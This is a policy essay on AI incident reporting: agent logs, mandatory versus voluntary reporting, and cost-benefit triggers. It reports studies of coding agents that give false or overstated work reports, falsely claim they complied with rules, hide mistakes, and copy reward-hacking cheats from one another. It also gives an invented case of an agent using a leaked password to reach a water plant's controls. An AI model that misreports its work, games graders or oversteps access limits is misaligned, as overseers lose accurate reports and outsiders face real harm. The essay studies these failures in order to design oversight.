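A closing message is the easiest record to collect because agents already write one, but it leaves out most of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which software developers used coding agents. The sessions with a log averaged 65 actions each, and the agent's final report referred to about one action in 11. Some omission is sensible, because few people want to know every file an agent opened. It is more worrying that the reports resembled the agent's stated plan more closely as its actions departed from that plan.

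Agents' reports also often contain false statements. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports with records of the work and found a false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. When a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted it was wrong or unsupported, the claim had usually overstated the task's success. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of those runs ended in a misleading report.

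Those failures look more like careless work than misconduct. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) is closer to incident reporting because it examined what agents wrote after breaking a rule. Gemma 4 26B falsely claimed to have complied in 12 of its 20 cases, while Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of its ten. The six models with the most violations each disclosed them in one to nine of their 19 or 20 cases, while the other six each did so in most of their cases.

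A monitoring body that counted agents' self-reports could rank models in the wrong order. Suppose one model breaks a rule in 100 of 1,000 runs and reports 5% of those violations, while another breaks it in 10 of 1,000 and reports 80%. The body would receive five reports from the first model and eight from the second, so the second would look worse even though it broke the rule less often.

A report with no confession is also weak evidence that the agent broke no rules. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 5% of runs and never confesses falsely. If it admits 45% of its violations, the highest rate among those six models, such a report lowers the chance of a violation from 5% to 2.8%. If it admits only 5% of them, the chance falls to 4.8%. A confession is far more informative, and a monitoring body should want to receive it.

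OpenAI's published cases show why agents may not report their own mistakes unprompted. Models that had left themselves notes about hiding mistakes often followed those notes, according to Hürriyet Daily News, though OpenAI said its six cases did not show how common this behaviour was.

OpenAI has also experimented with training models to confess. After its main answer, the model writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards this account only for honesty, so that admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the reward for the answer. This resembles a safe harbour for the model. Confession can't help when the model doesn't detect that it has broken a rule, and the training still depends on a way to judge whether the confession is true.

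Agents might be more willing to report one another than themselves. Google DeepMind had 100 agents work on 71 shared mathematical problems, and after the group had solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Import AI (2026) reports that the trick spread through a shared library and that the agents "solved" the other 34 problems within 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents acted as whistleblowers, according to tbreak. They audited false proofs, warned others and filed complaints, but had no way to stop the cheating.

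By contrast, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop a swarm of agents that had spread misbehaviour through a message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so few honest agents may have seen it. A channel for agents' complaints would be worth having if it could handle fake ones. Chan and colleagues warn that agents could produce many plausible false reports, which an attacker might use to distract a regulator.

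Agents' accounts are much more useful when someone can compare them with the software log. Yang and colleagues built a checker that does this, and it scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms. That was about 13 percentage points higher than the same AI model scored when simply asked to look for unfaithful claims in the report and the log. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar case for having agents record their reasons. If an agent claims to have ruled out a network fault, an investigator can see whether it ran any network checks. Agents' accounts are worth collecting because investigators can test them, even though they shouldn't believe them on their own.

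### When agents learn to cheat from each other

A log of one agent's actions may not show why the agent misbehaved, because it may have copied another agent. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote code for problems in which one test was faulty. They could pass that test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade.

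Among agents running on one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, but 94% did once they could see that a teammate's cheat had passed. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Catching cheats did not prevent other agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that saw those cheats in the team's record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

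A report that a safeguard had rejected a cheat would look like good news even if the cheat had spread to other agents. To detect the spread, the monitoring body would also need to know which agents had read the cheat and what they did next. Ordinary action logs can supply this information if they record what agents read as well as what they write, and if each agent has its own identifier.

Reports also need to arrive quickly. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent cut that number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. But when the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning. A human report due within 72 hours would be far too late for a trick that spreads in 27 minutes, so the first alert has to come from software.

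Vaid's results support comparing agents' records within a company more than sending them to an outside body. A company that runs all 256 agents can compare their logs itself. An outside body adds more when agents with different owners read each other's work, as they might on a public site for sharing code. The experiments covered only programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so cheating doesn't always spread.

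A shared record can also do harm. Vaid's agents learned to cheat from one, so a monitoring body shouldn't let agents browse detailed descriptions of successful cheats.

### Everything, or only the events?

An event filter will always miss things its authors didn't foresee. If the builder's software sent the monitoring body its whole log instead, the body could search old records when it learned of a new kind of problem.

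Storage is a fairly small obstacle if agents log only their actions. At 65 actions per session, a million sessions a day would produce 65 million entries. If each entry took two kilobytes, a day's entries would fit on an ordinary hard drive. Logs that also included everything the agents read would be far larger.

Reading the entries is harder. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 0.3% of the actions in their sessions matched a list of commands that are difficult to undo, such as deleting a folder and its contents. A filter for those commands would miss the forged letter but still select about 210,000 entries a day from the million sessions. If one person could check 200 a day, the body would need over a thousand staff, who would mostly be confirming that programmers had meant to delete their own files.

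AI can do much of this reading. OpenAI already uses AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations for signs of misaligned behaviour, but only where users' settings allow it to use their data to improve its models. A mandatory feed to a government body would presumably not give users that choice.

The strongest objection to continuous reporting is that logs will contain more personal information as people hand more of their errands to agents. The logs of an agent that books appointments, pays bills and answers messages could reveal its user's illnesses, debts and friendships. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that governments or deployers might use this information for unjustified surveillance, and that agents may be easier to watch than people because their activity passes through a few companies.

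Limiting access reduces this danger. The body could see totals by default, records without names when studying a pattern, and names only when it could show a need. The US commodity trading regulator collects identifying information on traders whose transactions exceed a threshold. A similar threshold could exempt a homeowner's agent while covering one that moves large sums or controls many other agents.

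It seems better for most agents to record their activity continuously but report only certain events. The deployer would keep the log for a fixed period, its software would send filtered reports, and the monitoring body could ask for older entries when a new problem was discovered. This would provide somewhat less early warning, since the body can't search for patterns in logs it doesn't hold. A dishonest deployer might also delete the log, although this would be easier to detect if fingerprints of the log were regularly deposited with the body. The advantage is that nobody has to build a central store of what everyone's agents have done.

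### Agents without identifiers

Someone who downloads a model and builds an agent from it can leave out the identifier and the event filter. A law could forbid this, but the people most likely to misuse an agent are also the most likely to ignore the law.

Chan and colleagues suggested that a cloud host could ask customers running large numbers of agents to prove that they keep records, and that a service such as a bank could refuse agents without an identifier. Neither measure would stop a small agent on its owner's computer from using the county's website as a person would. The county would not treat the missing identifier as suspicious, because its human applicants don't have one either. It could close that gap by making all applicants prove who they are, but they would all lose some privacy because of a few agents.

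Refusing unidentified agents would also push users, including those with good reasons to run their own agents, towards a few large suppliers. Free software for issuing identifiers would reduce this problem. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that gives websites free security certificates and helped make encrypted connections common.

A county also should not treat an identifier as a sign of good behaviour. Chan and colleagues cite a study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices, in which certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. The county can use an identifier to learn whom to contact, but this is useful only if the owner is willing to be found or someone can compel an answer.

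When an agent's owner is hiding, the county's log may be the only record that anyone else can use. The county could still send the monitoring body the forged letter, the time it was uploaded and the internet address it came from. Other counties may have received a letter with the same wording.

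## How high must the stakes be to justify a mandate?

A forged letter of consent costs a county a few hours' work, and hardly anyone would pass a law to prevent that. The usual argument for making developers report concerns much larger losses. It has four steps:

1. AI systems harm people who neither built them nor chose to use them.
2. Reports can reduce that harm.
3. Developers consider only the part of the benefit that comes back to them, so they report too little when they have a choice.
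4. The extra reports that a duty produces are worth more than they cost.

### Doubts about each step

Harm to outsiders is well documented but has so far been fairly small. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 cases that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which affected an outside party. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), none of the incidents that leading labs had recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

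The threat of lawsuits already gives developers a reason to learn from incidents, but it is least adequate for the largest disasters. Courts can make a developer worth $100 billion pay for a $10 million loss. But that developer can't pay for a $1 trillion disaster, so its owners would bear at most a tenth of the loss.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) bases its case for a legal duty on these extreme risks. It classes frontier AI development as "security-critical", alongside civilian nuclear power, aviation and some dangerous life sciences research. The comparison is reasonable as a claim about what could happen, but nobody has evidence about the likelihood of an AI disaster comparable to the record of real nuclear and aviation disasters that investigators can study.

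Whether reports reduce harm depends on what people do with them. The Frontier Model Forum warns that requiring companies to report incidents doesn't give anyone the capacity to respond. Anthropic searched its logs after OpenAI's July announcement, which is good evidence that one company's report can help another. But OpenAI made that announcement publicly. If it had sent a confidential form to a state office instead, Anthropic would have learned of it only if the office passed the warning on.

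Developers might also share enough without being required to, and whatever they would have shared anyway doesn't count as a benefit of a mandate. The Forum says its members' first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements, though it gives no figures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) says the details of how the agreement works in practice are unclear.

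### A calculation with guessed probabilities

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that AI agents cause some large loss, and that reporting cuts this risk by a tenth. Reporting then has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of preventing the loss. If p is the yearly risk, r the fraction by which reporting cuts it and L the loss, the expected yearly gain is:

p × r × L.

The guess of a tenth is close to the drop in identity theft complaints that Wei and Heim cite for laws on reporting data breaches to state officials. Nobody knows whether AI reporting would have as large an effect. The table shows the expected gain for this guess and three others.

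| Guess | $10 million loss | $1 billion loss | $1 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of 1 in 100, cut by a tenth | $10,000 | $1 million | $1 billion |
| Risk of 1 in 1,000, cut by a tenth | $1,000 | $100,000 | $100 million |
| Risk of 1 in 1,000, cut by a hundredth | $100 | $10,000 | $10 million |
| Risk of 1 in 100,000, cut by a hundredth | $1 | $100 | $100,000 |

Suppose also that reporting costs everyone involved a total of $500,000 a year. With the original guess, the duty breaks even at a loss of $5 billion. It would be a waste of money for a loss of $10 million or $1 billion, but well worth its cost for a loss of $1 trillion. If five developers each had to spend $500,000, the break-even loss would be $25 billion.

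For the $1 trillion loss, the expected gain is 200 times the cost, so it would still exceed the cost if the guessed risk were 100 times too high. It would not if the guess were 1,000 times too high, as in the last row, and no evidence rules that out. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) recommend giving no estimate of a trend in AI harm when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. By that standard, nobody should put a single number on the risk of a trillion-dollar disaster.

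The $10 million column can mislead in the opposite direction, because smaller losses probably happen more often. If agents caused five $10 million losses a year and reporting prevented a tenth of them, it would save $5 million a year, ten times its cost. Frequent moderate harm can therefore justify a duty to report even with no risk of catastrophe.

Two corrections weaken the case for a duty. If voluntary reports would already cut the risk by 8% and a duty would raise that to 10%, only the difference counts as the duty's benefit. Its gain on a $1 trillion loss falls from $100 million to $20 million, and the break-even loss rises to $25 billion. A badly designed duty could also increase the risk, for example if reports leaked to attackers or developers tested less. If these effects raised the risk by 12% while the reports cut it by 10%, the duty would cost an expected $20 million a year on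 top of the $500,000. Higher stakes would increase this expected loss, even though they make the cost of paperwork relatively small.

Reports may also help people find out which guess is right. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, and may leave people exposed if they wait. It presents California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later decisions.

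That evidence could be worth a lot. Suppose the yearly risk of a $1 trillion loss is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, with equal odds, and a safeguard costing $100 million a year would halve it. The safeguard would produce a net gain of $400 million a year if the risk is high and a net loss of almost $100 million if it is low. A government that doesn't know which risk it faces should buy the safeguard, for an average gain of about $150 million a year. If it could find out first, it would buy the safeguard only when the risk was high, and its average gain would rise to $200 million. Knowing the risk is therefore worth nearly $50 million a year, so a $500,000 reporting system would pay for itself if it had about a 1% chance of revealing which risk is the true one.

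### Waiting for harm

Reports of actual disasters can't supply that knowledge in time. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, a duty to report only actual disasters would take 1,000 years on average to produce its first report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm. At that ratio, a duty that also covered near misses would produce a report about every three years. The ratio for AI could be very different, but near misses are likely to provide most of the evidence about rare disasters.

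A developer may also never see the harm its model leads to. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a model that helps someone make a weapon and a thief who copies a model's weights. The developer may observe either event but not what happens afterwards. The paper would require a warning before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its result. International health rules already work this way for a few diseases, including smallpox, for which a country must report even a single case.

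Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria, which include an early trigger of this kind, on ten incidents. Five qualified for referral to international authorities for action, two for a lesser alert and three for neither. Many officials would presumably have wanted to hear about one of those three, an alleged terrorist plot involving the poison ricin. The researchers chose the incidents themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how the criteria would handle new ones.

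An invented case shows what a harm-based trigger can miss. A developer is testing an agent on a practice copy of a water company's billing website. The copy fails to load, so the agent finds the real company, logs in with a leaked password and reaches the controls of a treatment plant. It opens the page that sets the chlorine dose, then leaves without changing anything. A plant operator notices the strange login and changes the password.

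The American state laws probably wouldn't require a report, because the agent hurt nobody and showed no sign of deceiving its developer. Another developer's agent could do the same thing at another plant the next day and change the dose.

### How low should the trigger go?

A duty to report any uninstructed action on an outside system would cover the water plant as well as the garage application and the 20 incomplete visa applications that, according to Hoefer, an Anthropic model filed in May and August 2026. The State Department processed none of the visa applications.

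The cost of such false alarms is tolerable when the possible loss is large. A report that costs $5,000 to write and read is worth having even if it has only a 1 in 200,000 chance of helping to prevent a $1 billion loss. Officials' attention is harder to increase with money, and they may only skim the report about the water plant if it arrives among thousands of harmless ones.

GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum disagree mainly about near misses. GovAI would require companies to report them, while the Forum prefers voluntary sharing. Each has a good case for some near misses. A duty to report makes sense for the water plant, where thousands of people could have become ill, but makes little sense for a garage form that a website rejected because of a missing phone number.

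The law could separate these cases by listing specific events, such as an agent reaching the controls of physical infrastructure or someone stealing a model's weights, whether or not anything happened next. A list would leave the developer less room for judgment than a test based on how bad the result might have been, which the developer has a reason to understate. Officials would need the power to add to the list.

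Deadlines can depend on severity too. Abraham and colleagues suggest deadlines from 24 hours for the most severe incidents to 15 days for the mildest. A near miss does no harm, so its deadline should depend more on how soon a repeat is likely. In the water plant case, the developer should warn others within a day or so but can take longer to investigate. Allowing more time for the investigation would also meet the Forum's objection that short deadlines can force companies to report conclusions before finishing their analysis.

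Internal use could trigger a required report in two ways. GovAI recommends that the duty to report incidents cover models during training, evaluation and internal use. That would make clear that the duty covers the water plant case, which happened during a test. A law could also require a report whenever a developer starts using a powerful new model for its own work, even if nothing has gone wrong.

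*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* explains that officials might want to know about these deployments because a misaligned model that does AI research could put hidden flaws in code or corrupt the training data of later models. It suggests disclosing how long such models run without human steering and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. It also suggests reporting test results at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Developers could send the sensitive details to regulators privately.

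Requiring a report when a developer begins using a powerful model would cause few false alarms, because each company has only a few such models. But that report would not reveal that one of the developer's test environments had an open internet connection. This trigger suits a regular report, like the quarterly summaries of internal risk that New York expects from large developers, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Developers would still need to report incidents separately.

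Some harm consists of many small events, none of which would trigger a report by itself. Gomez and colleagues cite the Grok chatbot, which at its peak produced about 6,700 sexualised or otherwise non-consensual images an hour. EU rules address a similar problem in finance by requiring firms to add together computer failures that share a cause. Gomez and colleagues also suggest requiring a report when the rate of a constantly present harm changes abnormally. Officials would need usage figures to calculate that rate.

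### Stakes and verifiability together

The size of the possible harm helps show whether the government should intervene, and verifiability helps show which kind of rule would work. The table gives an example and a suitable rule for each combination of the two.

| | Outsiders have evidence | Only the developer has evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm is possible | An agent reaches a water plant's controls: duty to report | A model that does AI research writes private notes about hiding its mistakes: duty to keep records and admit inspectors |
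| Only minor harm is likely | An agent files a bogus garage application: voluntary channel, with a private notice to the county | A test agent wrongly claims to have read a whole file: voluntary channel |

A reporting duty suits the water plant because the water company's own record of the login could expose a developer that stayed silent.

Outsiders are unlikely to discover private notes, so a fine would not be much of a deterrent. If the developer has to keep the records, inspectors can check them directly. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* describes a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic cooperated, but a developer with more to hide might refuse unless the law gave inspectors a right to enter.

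Inspection costs more than reporting, so it takes higher stakes to justify. If inspectors cost $10 million a year and, like the reporting system, cut a 1 in 1,000 risk by a tenth, they would break even if the potential loss were $100 billion, compared with $5 billion for reporting. A regulator could lower the cost by inspecting only the few developers with the most capable models.

For the garage application, a full legal report would be a bigger burden than the harm itself. The law could require a short message to the county and let the developer decide whether to tell a shared monitoring body. A false claim about reading a file matters even less if it happens in a test and nobody relies on it. Requiring a report would produce paperwork that officials could rarely check and would seldom need.

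The weakness of this scheme is that nobody can be sure how serious a fault is from its first result. The garage application and the water plant break-in both happened because an agent went looking for a live website when a practice copy failed. If the developer had told others about the garage case, those others might have fixed their tests before an agent found the water plant. This is a strong reason to make voluntary reports of minor cases easy to file.

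An event can also become easier to check. If a cloud provider starts logging connections that leave test environments, outsiders gain evidence about break-ins that previously only the developer could see. Legislators could then replace some inspections with a duty to report.

### Four mixed systems and one water plant

Several proposals combine compulsory and voluntary reporting. The water plant case shows how much they differ.

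| Proposal | Must the developer report? | What else might officials learn? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Depends on how the law defines an incident | The water company's account | The company may not know an AI agent was responsible |
| Gailmard and colleagues | Probably not, because the agent was in a test | Voluntary reports from people affected | Incidents before deployment |
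| GovAI | Yes | Findings of an independent investigation, if the event is serious enough | Agents run by people outside the regulated companies |
| Frontier Model Forum | Probably not | Whatever the developer volunteers | The water company and other plants may hear nothing |

The broadest of these plans is *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. It proposed mandatory reports from certain organisations, voluntary reports from others, and a channel for reports from the public. An independent agency would investigate significant incidents, with help from automatic recorders like those on aircraft. The paper left the list of reportable incidents for later work. Sidhu and colleagues note that Dixon and Frase's 2025 follow-up counts near misses as incidents, so a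 law based on it could cover the water plant.

The public channel would be useful even if the developer reported nothing. The plant operator could report the strange login, and the agency could look for a matching connection in developers' logs. But the operator might assume the login was an ordinary break-in and never suspect an AI agent.

A public channel could also receive reports about agents that no large developer controls. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a June 2026 University of Toronto experiment. It showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads itself between machines, and adapt its strategy as it spread. If such a worm reached the water plant, frontier developers might have no record of it, and then a reporting duty limited to them would produce no report.

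In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues favour starting with a narrower mandate. Developers would have to report a small set of severe events, and anyone could volunteer reports of lesser harm. Officials would review the list regularly and expand it as they gained experience. The researchers worry that a broad or vague duty would discourage participation and overwhelm officials with poor reports.

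Gailmard and colleagues count security breaches as severe events, so a released agent that broke into the plant would probably qualify. But they designed their system for AI that is already in use, and the agent in this case was still in a test. They sensibly suggest passing on warnings by sending reports through agencies that already know the industry. For example, they would send failures of AI in medical devices to the drug and device regulator. A water regulator could similarly warn other plants about the leaked password. They acknowledge that their system couldn't show how common a problem was without figures on how much people use each model.

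GovAI's seven recommendations from September 2026 would probably yield the most information from this event. The developer would have to report it even though nobody was hurt and the agent was in a test. It would also have to preserve specified data, and more reliable attribution would help show whose agent had logged in. An independent investigation would follow if the event was serious enough. The developer would then have to plan how to fix its test environment, officials would check that it did so, and other developers would learn what had gone wrong. GovAI also proposes piloting safe harbours to encourage frank reports. The drawback is that there would be more reports, which would take more staff to handle.

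The Frontier Model Forum would limit mandatory reporting to clearly defined incidents and leave near misses to voluntary sharing. Its agreement covers dangerous hacking abilities and model autonomy, so a member could quickly tell the other five that its agent had reached a water plant's controls. Their engineers might fix similar tests within days, faster than most regulators could. The Forum also warns that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. That concern is fair, but under this arrangement a developer could describe the break-in to five competitors without telling the water company or a regulator.

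Anthropic's draft federal bill also has narrow duties, but it gives them to outside evaluators as well as developers. According to Baker Botts, registered evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill. An evaluator who saw the water plant logs might have to report them even if the developer didn't. The government could seek a court order to block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. This bar is high, but blocking a model burdens its developer far more than filing a report does, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence.

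Legislators could combine GovAI's compulsory rules with Dixon and Frase's public channel, which would leave the fewest gaps in the water plant case. To keep the number of reports manageable, they could start by requiring near-miss reports only for a short list of dangerous events, such as an agent reaching industrial controls, and leave the garage application to the voluntary channel.
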